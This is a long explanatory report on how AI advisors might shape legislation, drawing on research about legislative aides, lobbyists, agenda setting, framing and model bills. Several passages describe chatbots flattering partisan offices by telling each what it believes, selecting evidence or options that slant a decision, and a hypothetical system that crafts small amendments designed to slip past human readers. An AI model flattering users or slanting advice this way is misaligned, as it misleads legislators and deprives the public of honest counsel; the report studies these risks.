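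Andrew Hall argues in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI models, while some campaign websites stay open. The models then treat the campaigns' claims as neutral information. This can happen without anyone planting the claims, but a party that benefits has good reason to keep its website open. Likewise, a railway association's cost estimate would reach more aides unchallenged if the newspapers that scrutinised it blocked AI companies.

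Flattery is less likely to lead to capture than this kind of error. A gap in what models can read affects both parties' offices in the same way, but flattery pushes Democratic and Republican offices in different directions. Much of its effect on a vote could therefore cancel out, leaving the chamber more divided without tilting it towards industry.

It is unclear whether companies profit from flattery. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, describes a study in which people trusted flattering answers more than balanced ones, couldn't tell which were which, and were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered a more flattering version of a model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also tested 102 other models and saw no trend towards more flattery. These findings are compatible if people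 like some flattery but not more than they already get. In that case, companies have little reason to add or remove it.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, but a company could come close to meeting it through neglect. This could happen if its staff knew that its chatbot was too favorable to the AI industry and fixed other faults but not that one. An investigator would need the company's records of reported and repaired faults to prove this.

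Rules against intentional bias may not cover accidental bias. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes US government guidance that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Bias that comes from blocked news sites doesn't break this rule. A chatbot that agrees with both Esken's office and Merz's might qualify for the exception, because each office prompted the answer it got.

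### Remedies when nobody is to blame

If someone is steering an AI advisor, the remedy is to expose them or take away their control. But faults that arise without anyone steering could persist under a new owner, so the remedy is for developers to engineer the advisor better and for offices to use it more carefully.

Developers may already be making progress. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment on moral dilemmas in which researchers added a view to the prompt and varied who supposedly held it. The supposed source affected the five newer models much less than older ones. But Loi found that the source had large effects on GPT-6 Sol, so an office can't assume that a new model is free of the problem.

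The easiest step for users is to ask for balance. A researcher recommends this in Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026). The article reports that all 21 models in a study adapted their answers to the user's bias. Asking for balance may not be enough, because both German offices had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

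A better check is to ask the question twice, once as a supporter of the bill and once as an opponent, and see whether the AI's account of the evidence changes. Researchers can go further with a test that Egorov and Sonin propose, varying what the user wants separately from what the user believes. This shows how much an AI's answers respond to the facts, even when researchers can't change the facts themselves.

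Offices can also leave the member's name and party out of the prompt and start a new chat for each question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often flatter more when they can draw on a user's earlier conversations. The Democratic office that considered feeding a model its member's past statements would give it even more to agree with.

Asking the AI twice won't reliably expose invented reasons, so for an unusual bill the aide has to read the sponsor's documents or call the sponsor's office. Staff also need clearer instructions for reviewing AI output than they usually get. AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance in several countries tells staff to check the output, but not how to spot an answer that is accurate but slanted.

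Two matching answers can also mislead the aide into trusting them. They show that the chatbot isn't simply following the user, but if its maker had deliberately biased it, both answers would share that bias.

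## Do staff and lobbyists change what legislators do?

Slanted, flattering or mistaken advice can distort legislation only if legislators act on it. Research on human advisers suggests that legislators often act on advice when writing bills and choosing what to work on, but much less often when voting on matters that divide the parties.

### How much party and district explain

A US representative's party and the district's presidential vote predict most of the representative's voting record. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) used scores that place each House member from 1997 to 2010 on a left–right scale based on their recorded votes. Party, district, and the member's gender, race and ethnicity together explained at least 88% of the variation in these scores in every two-year Congress, and 93% in 2007–08.

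That leaves advisers little room to influence votes, though perhaps more than it seems. A score of this kind summarizes a member's whole record in one number. If a member casts 1,000 votes in a Congress and an adviser changes one of them, on an obscure amendment, the score barely moves. But if the amendment would have failed by 205 votes to 225, and the same adviser changes the votes of 11 members, it passes by 216 to 214.

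In this figure, the effect of any advice that differs between the parties also counts as an effect of party. Lobbyists mostly advise their allies. If a union persuaded Democrats and a trade association persuaded Republicans, the statistics would show only that the parties disagreed.

### Aides who change offices

Legislators tend to hire aides who agree with them, so a match between an aide's advice and a legislator's vote doesn't show who influenced whom. The political scientist John Kingdon noticed such a match in the 1970s and attributed it largely to hiring. He later conceded that aides might have more influence on votes than he had described.

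Montgomery and Nyhan looked for influence that aides carry from one office to another. They used employment records to find House members who had employed the same senior or policy aide in the current Congress or one of the previous two. They then tested whether these members were more alike than their party, district and other traits would predict. Their measure is the predicted change in a member's score when the scores of members linked to them by a shared aide rise by one point.

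The estimated effect on voting was 0.028, so if an aide's other employer voted ten points further right, a member would be expected to vote about 0.3 points further right. The effect appeared only when Montgomery and Nyhan included policy aides, such as legislative assistants. With chiefs of staff and legislative directors alone, it was close to zero. One explanation is that policy aides spend their time on the hundreds of minor matters that come to a vote, while senior aides run the office and negotiate with party leaders.

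Senior aides seemed to affect how far a member's bills got. Montgomery and Nyhan used a legislative effectiveness score, which rises with the number of bills a member has, their importance and their progress towards becoming law. The estimate for members who had shared a senior aide was 0.043. Including policy aides reduced it to 0.013, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

These effects may partly reflect aides choosing similar employers. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at members who would share a senior aide in the next two Congresses but had not yet done so. An aide they had yet to share couldn't have made them more alike, so any similarity would point to aides' choice of employers. The estimate for effectiveness was 0.027, but it was too imprecise to rule out either zero or a figure larger than the main result. They couldn't run this test on voting because members' scores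 hardly change from one Congress to the next. The results also rest on a small minority of staff, since only 12% of senior and policy aides had held such a job with more than one member.

Sharing an aide doesn't always make legislators vote alike. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, several legislators share a personal aide. In votes between 2015 and 2018, two members of the same party who shared an aide voted the same way about 77% of the time, compared with 84% for pairs who didn't. Aides there often move to different legislators from one session to the next and are expected to keep each legislator's business confidential.

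### Who writes the bills

Aides influence legislators' bills much more than their votes. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, studied House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 covering about 15,000 personal aides, roughly 2,800 of whom changed offices.

To see how the method works, suppose an office introduces ten bills a quarter and drops to eight when an aide leaves, while the aide's new office rises from six to eight. The aide probably adds about two bills a quarter. Kao and Ji combined thousands of such moves to estimate how much each aide and each representative contributed. They then compared the more productive half of offices with the less productive half and calculated how much of the gap was due to staff. They did the same for the political content of bills.

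| Difference between offices | Share due to staff |
|---|---|
| Number of bills introduced | 49% |
| Number of bills leaving committee or passing the House | 20–25% |
| Number of bills becoming law | About 40% |
| Left–right position of bills, all offices | About 30% |
| Left–right position of bills, within a party | None |
| Position of bills on less partisan issues | 78% |

The first three rows come from Kao and Ji's simplest method. Across their methods, staff accounted for at least 40% of the gap in bills introduced, and for about 65% when Kao and Ji included aides who never changed offices. Output changed as soon as an aide arrived, and the change lasted until the aide left. Output had not been rising before the aide arrived, which counts against the idea that good aides simply join offices that are improving.

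The smaller share for bills leaving committee is plausible because committee staff and party leaders take over at that stage. Personal aides therefore have more influence over what a member proposes than over whether the House accepts it.

The estimates of political content are weaker. Kao and Ji could place a bill on the left–right scale only if the House had taken a recorded vote on it, and most bills never receive one. When they placed bills in a different way, the staff share across all offices fell from about 30% to 1.5%. Both methods suggest that representatives, not aides, decide how liberal or conservative their bills are. Kao and Ji also suggest that aides make extreme members more moderate, but under the second method that effect could be zero.

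The 78% in the last row is the most relevant to quiet capture, because it concerns issues on which party doesn't predict votes well. But scholars disagree about what this second scale measures, so the result can't show that aides control any particular kind of obscure bill.

Kao and Ji's method also credits an aide with anything that follows the aide from office to office. If a lobbyist supplies draft bills to the same aide in three successive jobs, those bills count as the aide's work. Some of the influence that Kao and Ji attribute to staff may therefore belong to lobbyists.

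### Does experience help?

Kao and Ji found no statistically significant link between an aide's years in Congress and the aide's output, whereas representatives who had served ten terms were about twice as productive as newcomers. They also found that the most productive aides had shorter careers in Congress, which fits the common worry that lobbying firms hire the best ones away.

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018), as described by Kao and Ji, found that experienced aides helped new members and committee chairs but not the average member. New members have the most to learn about procedure, and chairs have the most opportunities to use what an aide knows. The finding is a correlation, however, and ambitious members may both seek out experienced aides and work harder on their bills.

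The effect of losing staff is hard to test because cuts usually hit every office at once. A rare exception came in 1995, when the House abolished legislative service organisations, which were caucuses with their own staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a study of the members who had led these groups, which found that losing this help can make members less effective. But the House had just passed from Democratic to Republican control, so any Democrats among those leaders lost their majority at the same time as their staff.

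### What aides think voters want

Aides also tell members what their constituents think, and they are often badly wrong. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in House and Senate offices in August 2016. They asked each aide to guess what percentage of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large public surveys.

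Of the aides who answered, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated, support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama. Aides' guesses leaned towards their own opinions on all five policies. Neither long service in Congress nor a close re-election race made aides more accurate.

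Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups made larger mistakes about public opinion. The groups may have misled them, or aides who already had a mistaken view of the public may have preferred groups that shared it. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices ask stakeholders for their opinions as well as receiving unsolicited ones, so an aide partly chooses whom to hear from.

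Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues looked for direct influence in two experiments. In one, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. They were more likely to think the letters represented their constituents' views if the letters came from employees of a large business than if they came from ordinary constituents.

The other experiment produced a striking but unreliable estimate that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective on a policy from a donor in the past year. Aides saw a list of people, such as a business representative and a union representative, and reported how many had given them a new perspective in that time. Half of the aides saw an extra item, a group that had donated to their member's campaign. Because aides reported only a total, nobody could tell whether a particular aide had counted the donor. The average was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, and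 the estimate comes from the difference.

With so few aides, however, the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to almost 100%. Aides also weren't asked whether the donation made any difference, so one who learned something useful from a group that happened to be a donor would count towards the 45%.

Only 101 aides, 9.6% of those invited, took part in the survey. Their offices resembled Congress as a whole in most respects, though Democrats were overrepresented. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not examine whether aides' mistakes changed any vote or bill.

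### Giving information at random

Experiments can show whether better information changes what politicians do, because researchers choose at random who gets it. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a proposal before the state legislature, then sent some legislators, chosen at random, the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

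This is the clearest evidence that information can change votes, but it covers one issue in one small chamber. Legislators also have an unusually strong reason to care what their own voters think, so a memo on a bill's technical merits might have had less effect.

Zelizer tested the effect of policy briefings in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). Randomly chosen members of a state legislature received briefings on particular bills, which made them more likely to cosponsor those bills. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) found that legislators also took cues from colleagues who had been briefed, so a briefing could influence members who never read it. But cosponsoring a bill is a small commitment, and many cosponsored bills never reach a vote.

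Research findings can also change policy outside legislatures. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with officials in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. A mayor can adopt this policy without persuading a legislature, and few organised groups oppose a cheap way to collect taxes already due. The result therefore shows that good evidence can fill a gap in what politicians know, but it does not show that evidence can overcome a conflict of interests.

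### What clients pay lobbyists for

The best-known studies of lobbyists measure their income, because lobbying firms must report it. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator suffered an immediate and lasting 24% drop in revenue when that senator left office. In an earlier column, *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists* (2010), they estimated the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year.

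A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about health policy, so the drop suggests that clients had been paying for their lobbyist's connection to the senator. The drop was larger when the senator had been more powerful. According to an earlier version of *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, lobbyists who had worked for House members suffered a similar loss only if the member was senior or sat on an important committee.

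A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reports that former aides' lobbying revenue fell sharply even when their senator left unexpectedly, though there were few such cases. These cases matter because senators often leave when their party is doing badly, which could hurt their former aides' business regardless of the lost connection.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tested more directly whether lobbyists mainly sell contacts or expertise. They used the reports that lobbyists file with the Senate. According to UBC News' *Connections trump expertise for U.S. federal lobbyists, study suggests* (2011), these are filed twice a year and name the firm and its client. When politicians they knew moved to other committees, lobbyists tended to follow them to the new subjects. Lobbyists who mainly sold expertise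 would have stuck to their old subjects. A lobbyist close to a member who moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, would be likely to start lobbying on defence.

Bertrand and colleagues also found a group of experts that politicians of both parties listened to. Expertise therefore has some value of its own, but lobbyists earned a premium more consistently for their connections than for their expertise.

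Both studies are limited because they measure what clients buy rather than what legislators do. A client may pay $177,000 for a meeting that changes nothing. Access may also be a way to deliver information, since a senator is more likely to believe a former aide than a stranger with the same figures.

Judging by their spending, interest groups may try to persuade legislators as well as help their allies. De Figueiredo and Cameron (2019), in *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, analysed more than 50,000 annual records of interest groups' lobbying spending in 12 US states. Groups spent more when the legislature was further from their own views. In a sample of 38 states, lobbying spending was 23% higher in years when legislatures wrote budgets.

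De Figueiredo and Cameron tested the theory that groups spend heavily to signal that they take their own claims seriously. In this theory, a hostile legislature needs more convincing than a friendly one. The data fit, but they could also fit Hall and Deardorff's theory, because a group's few allies in a hostile legislature may need more help. De Figueiredo and Cameron did not observe whom the groups lobbied or whether the spending changed any decision.

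### Where advice has the most effect

The evidence that staff and lobbyists influence legislators is strongest for how many bills an office introduces and which bills a legislator cosponsors. There is also fairly good evidence that they affect what legislators pay attention to. Hall and Miler found that members who had more contact with friendly lobbyists argued the lobbyists' case more often. There is little evidence that advisers can move a member far to the left or right of the position that party and district would predict.

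The most important gap in the research concerns votes on obscure matters. Montgomery and Nyhan's result for policy aides and Kao and Ji's for less partisan issues both suggest that aides have more influence on such votes, but neither study examined them separately. A direct test would check whether members' votes shift more after they change advisers when party leaders have given no instructions than when they have.

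Bill content falls in between. Aides write much of the text, and members seem to set its general political direction. But a bill can be exactly as conservative as its sponsor wants and still contain a definition that exempts one company, which would not show up in a left–right score.

### What carries over to an AI advisor

An AI advisor can't sell access to a senator, so we can learn little about its influence from the income studies. Its closest human counterparts are the experts in Bertrand and colleagues' study, whom politicians of both parties listened to. If clients pay mainly for contacts, free expertise will not put well-connected lobbyists out of business.

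Legislative aides depend on their employers for promotion and for a good reputation with future employers, which gives them a reason to be loyal. Aides who hope to join a lobbying firm can also have a reason to please it. A chatbot has no career, so neither incentive applies to it, but its maker has business interests of its own.

Members choose aides much more carefully than they choose software. Kao and Ji simulated about 10 million swaps of legislative aides between offices and found only 897 that would have left both offices better off. Aides are already well matched to their employers, so studies of aides may find small effects on votes because the two seldom disagree. An AI advisor comes with an office's software licence and may disagree with the member more often. Its advice could then change more votes, or members could trust it less and ignore it.

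A single chatbot can also advise hundreds of offices in both parties, far more than a human aide does. Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy aides in Montgomery and Nyhan's records worked for members of both parties, and most members who shared an aide did so with only one other member. But multiplying the effect of one shared aide by the number of offices would be a mistake, because aides may make two offices more alike by keeping in touch with former colleagues and arranging joint work, which a chatbot doesn't do. A chatbot is more like the shared aides in Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, who kept each legislator's business separate and did not make their legislators vote alike.

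A chatbot's answer also lacks the signal that lobbying money provides. When a railway association spends a year's budget fighting one clause, a legislator learns that the clause matters to railways, even if she doesn't believe the association's figures. A chatbot will write ten pages against any clause for almost no money, so she can't judge how much is at stake from the length and polish of its memo.

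In Congress, most AI advice will probably reach members through aides, who can reject it. If so, the studies of staff support Hall and Deardorff's warning that measuring only votes would understate the effect of such help. Kao and Ji's finding that even excellent aides can't make up for an ineffective representative also fits the expectation that help adds most in productive offices.

An AI advisor could do the most good by telling aides what their voters think. In Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' survey, 72% of aides misjudged voters' support for carbon limits by more than 7 percentage points, so a chatbot that looked up a published estimate for the district would have been more accurate than most of them. Butler and Nickerson's experiment suggests that correcting such errors could change legislators' votes. But the aides' errors leaned towards their own opinions, and a flattering chatbot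 would tend to confirm those opinions.

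## How framing, agenda setting and first drafts shape a vote

An adviser can change a law without changing any legislator's aims or saying anything false. Legislators choose among the options that reach them, judge those options on the evidence they have seen, and often start from a text someone else wrote. Whoever supplies the options, evidence or text can therefore affect the result, even if every legislator votes for the option they like best.

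### Leaving out an option

Agenda setting means deciding which problems and options a legislature considers, and in what order. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed a simple case in which one person makes a single proposal and voters either accept it or keep the status quo. With local school budget votes in mind, they assumed that the proposer, such as a school superintendent, wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps out of a sincere belief that the schools need it.

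Suppose a legislature spends $20 million a year on railway inspectors. The median member, who stands in the middle when members line up by how much they would like to spend, wants $50 million. She prefers whichever figure is closer to 50, so she likes 80 exactly as much as 20. Anything from 20 to 80 will pass, because she and everyone who wants to spend more will support it. A committee chair who wants 90 therefore proposes 80 and gets it. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. A real chair might ask for 79.)

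The chair's power depends on what happens if the proposal fails:

| Spending if the proposal fails ($ million) | Most the median member will accept | What the chair gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Members are in the weakest position when a programme is about to expire, because rejecting a bad offer leaves them with nothing. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters may be better off if the proposer can raise some money without asking them, since the proposer can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

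An AI advisor can change a vote by leaving out an option. Suppose the median member would prefer to spend 50 on inspectors. Her aide asks a chatbot how much to spend and gets three proposals: keep the current 20, match a neighbouring country at 75, or give the rail union the 90 it asks for. The member picks 75 because it is closest to 50. The chatbot described all three proposals accurately, but she would have chosen 50 if it had been on the list.

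A legislator choosing a sum of money might well think of a middle figure herself. She is less likely to notice that a different kind of option is missing, such as making railways pay more for the damage their accidents cause. If most published work on rail safety discusses inspectors, a chatbot could leave out liability without anyone intending it. The office that would otherwise have proposed the liability rule may have asked the same chatbot and overlooked the option too.

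### Choosing which evidence to gather

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that honest evidence can sway a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows that the person supplying it wants a particular result. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must report everything to the judge. The same reasoning applies when a legislator votes on a bill.

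Suppose members think a bill has a 30% chance of being good and will support it only if the chance is at least 50%. Without any study, they reject it. A perfect study would win their support 30% of the time. The bill's backers can do better with a study that always comes out favourable if the bill is good, but also comes out favourable three times in seven if it is bad. For 100 bills like this one, the results would be:

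| | Good bills | Bad bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Unfavourable report | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half the bills with favourable reports are good, so a favourable report raises the chance that a bill is good from 30% to exactly 50%, which is enough for members to support it. The backers win 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect study. They can't win more often, because if more than 30 bad bills got favourable reports, fewer than half the bills with such reports would be good and members would ignore the reports.

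The members gain nothing from this study. If they follow the reports, they correctly reject 40 bad bills and support 30 good ones, so they are right about 70 of the 100. They would be right just as often if they rejected every bill without reading anything, because 70 of the bills are bad.

Backers could design such a study by choosing where to run a pilot or how long to follow the results. An AI advisor makes a similar choice when it selects which studies to look for. But Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the decision-maker knows how the investigation was designed, and an aide seldom knows how a chatbot picked its sources. Members who mistook a slanted selection for a neutral one would give a favourable report too much weight, and the advisor could then win more than 60% of the time.

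The method works here because members can only vote yes or no. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a politician can choose any policy along a scale, and a lobbyist does best by commissioning either a study that reveals everything or no study. Yet they note that industry-funded studies seem to favour the industry. Among other possible explanations, the audience may not be fully rational, or lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards. If their example is a good guide, selective evidence should be more useful for winning a final vote than for changing a budget figure in committee.

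Caution gives members only partial protection. Robertson found that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is far more afraid of convicting an innocent person than of acquitting a guilty one, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that fear. Suppose members want to be 75% sure before they support a bill. The backers can commission a stricter study that gives favourable reports to all 30 good bills and only 10 bad ones, and win 40% of the time. If they underestimated members' caution and used the earlier study, they would never win.

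### Two accurate summaries of one bill

Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that makes one choice look better. Imagine a bill that requires better brakes on freight trains. It would cost railways $300 million a year and reduce deaths in freight accidents from 500 a year to 450. A chatbot could summarise it in either of these ways:

- The bill would save 50 lives every year, at a cost of less than a dollar per American.
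- The bill would cost railways $300 million a year, or $6 million for each death it prevents, and 90% of freight deaths would still occur.

Both summaries are correct, and an aide who checked every number would find no mistake in either.

Politicians are at least as susceptible to framing as other people. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One was a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Politicians chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Under one wording, the first programme would save 200 people, and the gamble offered a one-third chance of saving everyone. Under the other, 400 people would die under the first programme, and the gamble carried a two-thirds chance that everyone would die. The two wordings describe identical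 choices. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* gives the results for 154 members of parliament:

| Country | Chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved | Chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 40% | 82% |
| Canada | 34% | 79% |
| Israel | 53% | 68% |

The same problem had, if anything, a smaller effect on 515 Canadian citizens. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) also found that wording changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

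In these experiments, politicians made hypothetical choices without an aide, a party or an opponent. A member who hears both summaries of the brake bill before voting should be harder to sway than one who sees only the first. The experiments best match the many small decisions that members make after reading a single summary.

Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians stuck more firmly than other people to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. An adviser often has some choice about which option to present that way. If a tax credit expires in December, the adviser can accurately describe the credit as current policy, which makes renewal look like the cautious choice, or say just as accurately that current law ends the credit, which makes renewal look like new spending.

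Cosponsorship in Pennsylvania shows how much can depend on a summary. Members of the state House recruit cosponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and don't say who wrote it. Thomas Murt, a Republican member, was stunned when reporters told him that he had sponsored or cosponsored 72 bills largely copied from texts by outside groups. One protected a company from asbestos claims, although Murt said he would never support limiting victims' right to sue. He had signed on based on a description of the bill, and legislative offices now use chatbots to write similar descriptions.

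### Bills that arrive already written

Murt's bills came from a large trade in model bills, ready-made texts that legislators can introduce as their own. The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies together with state legislators, most of them Republicans, to write bills. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, reports that legislators paid $50 a year to belong and companies paid at least $7,000. ALEC makes no campaign donations but offers bill text, research and expert witnesses. In the early 1990s it said it answered 100 to 200 research requests from legislators a month, many within hours. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and announce them as his own.

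Hertel-Fernandez combined a leaked list of ALEC's successes in 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. ALEC counted 231 new laws based on its models, and the median state passed three. The survey asked legislators how they divided their time between policy, such as studying bills and building coalitions, and other work, such as campaigning and helping constituents. Hertel-Fernandez's statistical model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in the state where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two where they spent the largest. It also predicts eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal.

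Conservatism and scarce legislative resources reinforced each other. Moving from the best-resourced legislature to the worst-resourced added 11 ALEC laws among the most conservative states and three among the most liberal, though the increase of three could be due to chance. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, since free help is most useful to allies who are short of time. In a sample of ten states, conservative and junior legislators were also the most likely to sponsor ALEC bills.

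This evidence covers one year and 49 states, and the count comes from an organisation with a reason to claim credit. States whose legislators spend little time on policy may also differ in ways the analysis missed. Still, the gap between 14 and two is large, and it fits the wider tendency of poorly resourced legislatures to copy more. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compared the wording of bills on 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. It concluded that such legislatures most likely copied more from other states because they lacked money for staff. On two other issues, legislators tended to start from interest groups' models rather than other states' laws, according to a blog post published by LSE (2015).

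In 2019, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the widest search for copied bills. The two newspapers used text-matching software to compare nearly a million bills with known model bills. They found more than 10,000 near-copies introduced over eight years, and more than 2,100 of them became law. Over 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. Reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew that they had introduced a model bill, but 20 didn't know where the text came from or said they had written at least part of it.

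The total overstates the influence of special interests in one respect. ALEC's models accounted for nearly 2,900 of the bills, but the Center for Public Integrity reports that the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that advises states, accounted for more than 4,300. Matching text can also be harmless. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that many states have nearly identical seat-belt laws and most opioid bills share a standard definition. But the total also undercounts borrowing, because the software missed bills that took an idea from a model and reworded it.

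The counts also don't show what legislators would have done without the model bills. A conservative legislature would probably have passed some limits on lawsuits anyway. But Hertel-Fernandez told reporters that inexperienced members often know they are conservative and pro-business without knowing which bills follow from that, and that groups like ALEC "fill in what it means to be a conservative Republican". The draft gives these members specific aims without changing their general ones.

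Copying can also make a law less effective, whoever wrote the original. Jansa examined state laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation, and told Route Fifty (2022) that copying reduced their success by about 12%. He added that most of the benefit comes from having the policy at all.

AI could reduce or increase this kind of dependence. A legislator with no staff can now get a bill written for local conditions in minutes, instead of borrowing one from ALEC. But a chatbot is trained on existing laws, and some model bills appear in many of them. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act, for example, became law in 12 states. A member who asks for a bill on asbestos claims may get ALEC's provisions in new wording. The member would not recognise the source, and software that looks for matching text would not detect it.

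### Amendments too small to notice

A supplier who can't write the whole bill may settle for changing one phrase. Suppose a rail-safety bill covers every company "operating" more than 500 miles of track, and an amendment changes "operating" to "owning". A company that leases its track is now exempt. The bill keeps its title, its cost estimate changes little, and its supporters still vote for it.

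The political scientist Amy McKay called such changes microlegislation. McKay studied 564 amendments to President Obama's health care bill that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments turned directly into amendments, and amendments were more likely to pass if the groups behind them had donated to senators on the committee. Hall and Miler found no such effect of donations in their study of air pollution rules, but they counted arguments that members made in public, where a favour is easier to spot.

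Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe McKay's work in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security, 2023) and argue that AI could produce microlegislation on a large scale. Their imagined system has three parts. The first writes huge numbers of small changes to a bill and predicts which ones a human reader would overlook. The second estimates how much each change would be worth to a client. The third works out which legislators to approach, and how. Human lobbyists would still have to get the meetings and make the donations.

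Schneier and Sanders called this system hypothetical, and the models of the time were not good enough to build it. Nay, in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, asked GPT-3.5 whether particular bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 71% of the time. It also wrote a letter in which a drug company endorsed a bill to have Medicare negotiate drug prices. Models now read and draft legal text far better than that, so that part of the system looks practical. Estimating what a phrase is worth to a company is harder, because its value can depend on contracts and business plans that only the company knows. A company using the system for itself would have that information.

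Legislators can use the same ability defensively. An aide could have a chatbot compare two versions of a bill and list who gains from each change. The aide needs time to do this between the amendment and the vote, which is one reason Schneier and Sanders want legislatures to allow more time and rely less on enormous bills that must pass by a deadline. Someone also has to suspect that a one-word change is worth checking.

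### The Emirates' plan to draft laws with AI

The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI from the start of the lawmaking process. In April 2025 it announced a system to draft new laws and review existing ones. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the system would make the process "faster and more precise" (The Decoder, *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules*). A month later, officials said it should cut the time to make a law from months to weeks and simulate a law's effects in advance (UAE Government, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025). Human legislators would approve every law.

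The UAE Government (2026) published a white paper on the plan in January, written with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, part of the Emirati AI company G42. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* explains that the system would bring together all the country's laws and court rulings, find gaps and conflicts, and draft legislation for people to review. One of its stated principles is to put clear and coherent law ahead of faster law.

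The system is not finished. In a speech in November 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government hoped to offer it to legislators, lawyers and public bodies in 2027, and that it should speed up lawmaking by as much as 70% (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). Ministers may already be getting AI advice from a separate adviser, made up of 32 AI assistants, that the Cabinet approved in September. It will analyse policies and legislation and recommend decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026).

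The promise that people will make the final decision is weaker than it sounds. Romer and Rosenthal's voters also made the final decision, and the proposer still got 80. A system that identifies a gap in the law and drafts the text to fill it makes both of the choices that matter most in their model. Reviewers can ask for something different, but they will have less time to think of it if the whole process is 70% faster. The Emirates also have fewer rival proposers than most countries, because the Cabinet initiates federal laws and the partly elected Federal National Council mainly advises. The share of the system's drafts that reviewers reject or substantially rewrite would be a good measure of their control.

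### Rival amendments, committees, parties and lawyers

Legislatures had defences against slanted advice long before AI, the most direct being a rival amendment. If any member can propose spending 50 on rail inspectors, the chair's proposal of 80 loses, because a majority prefers 50 to every other figure. But leaders in the US House often bring bills to the floor under rules that limit or forbid amendments. A member who dislikes one clause of a huge spending bill also has little chance of removing it if the government will shut down without the bill.

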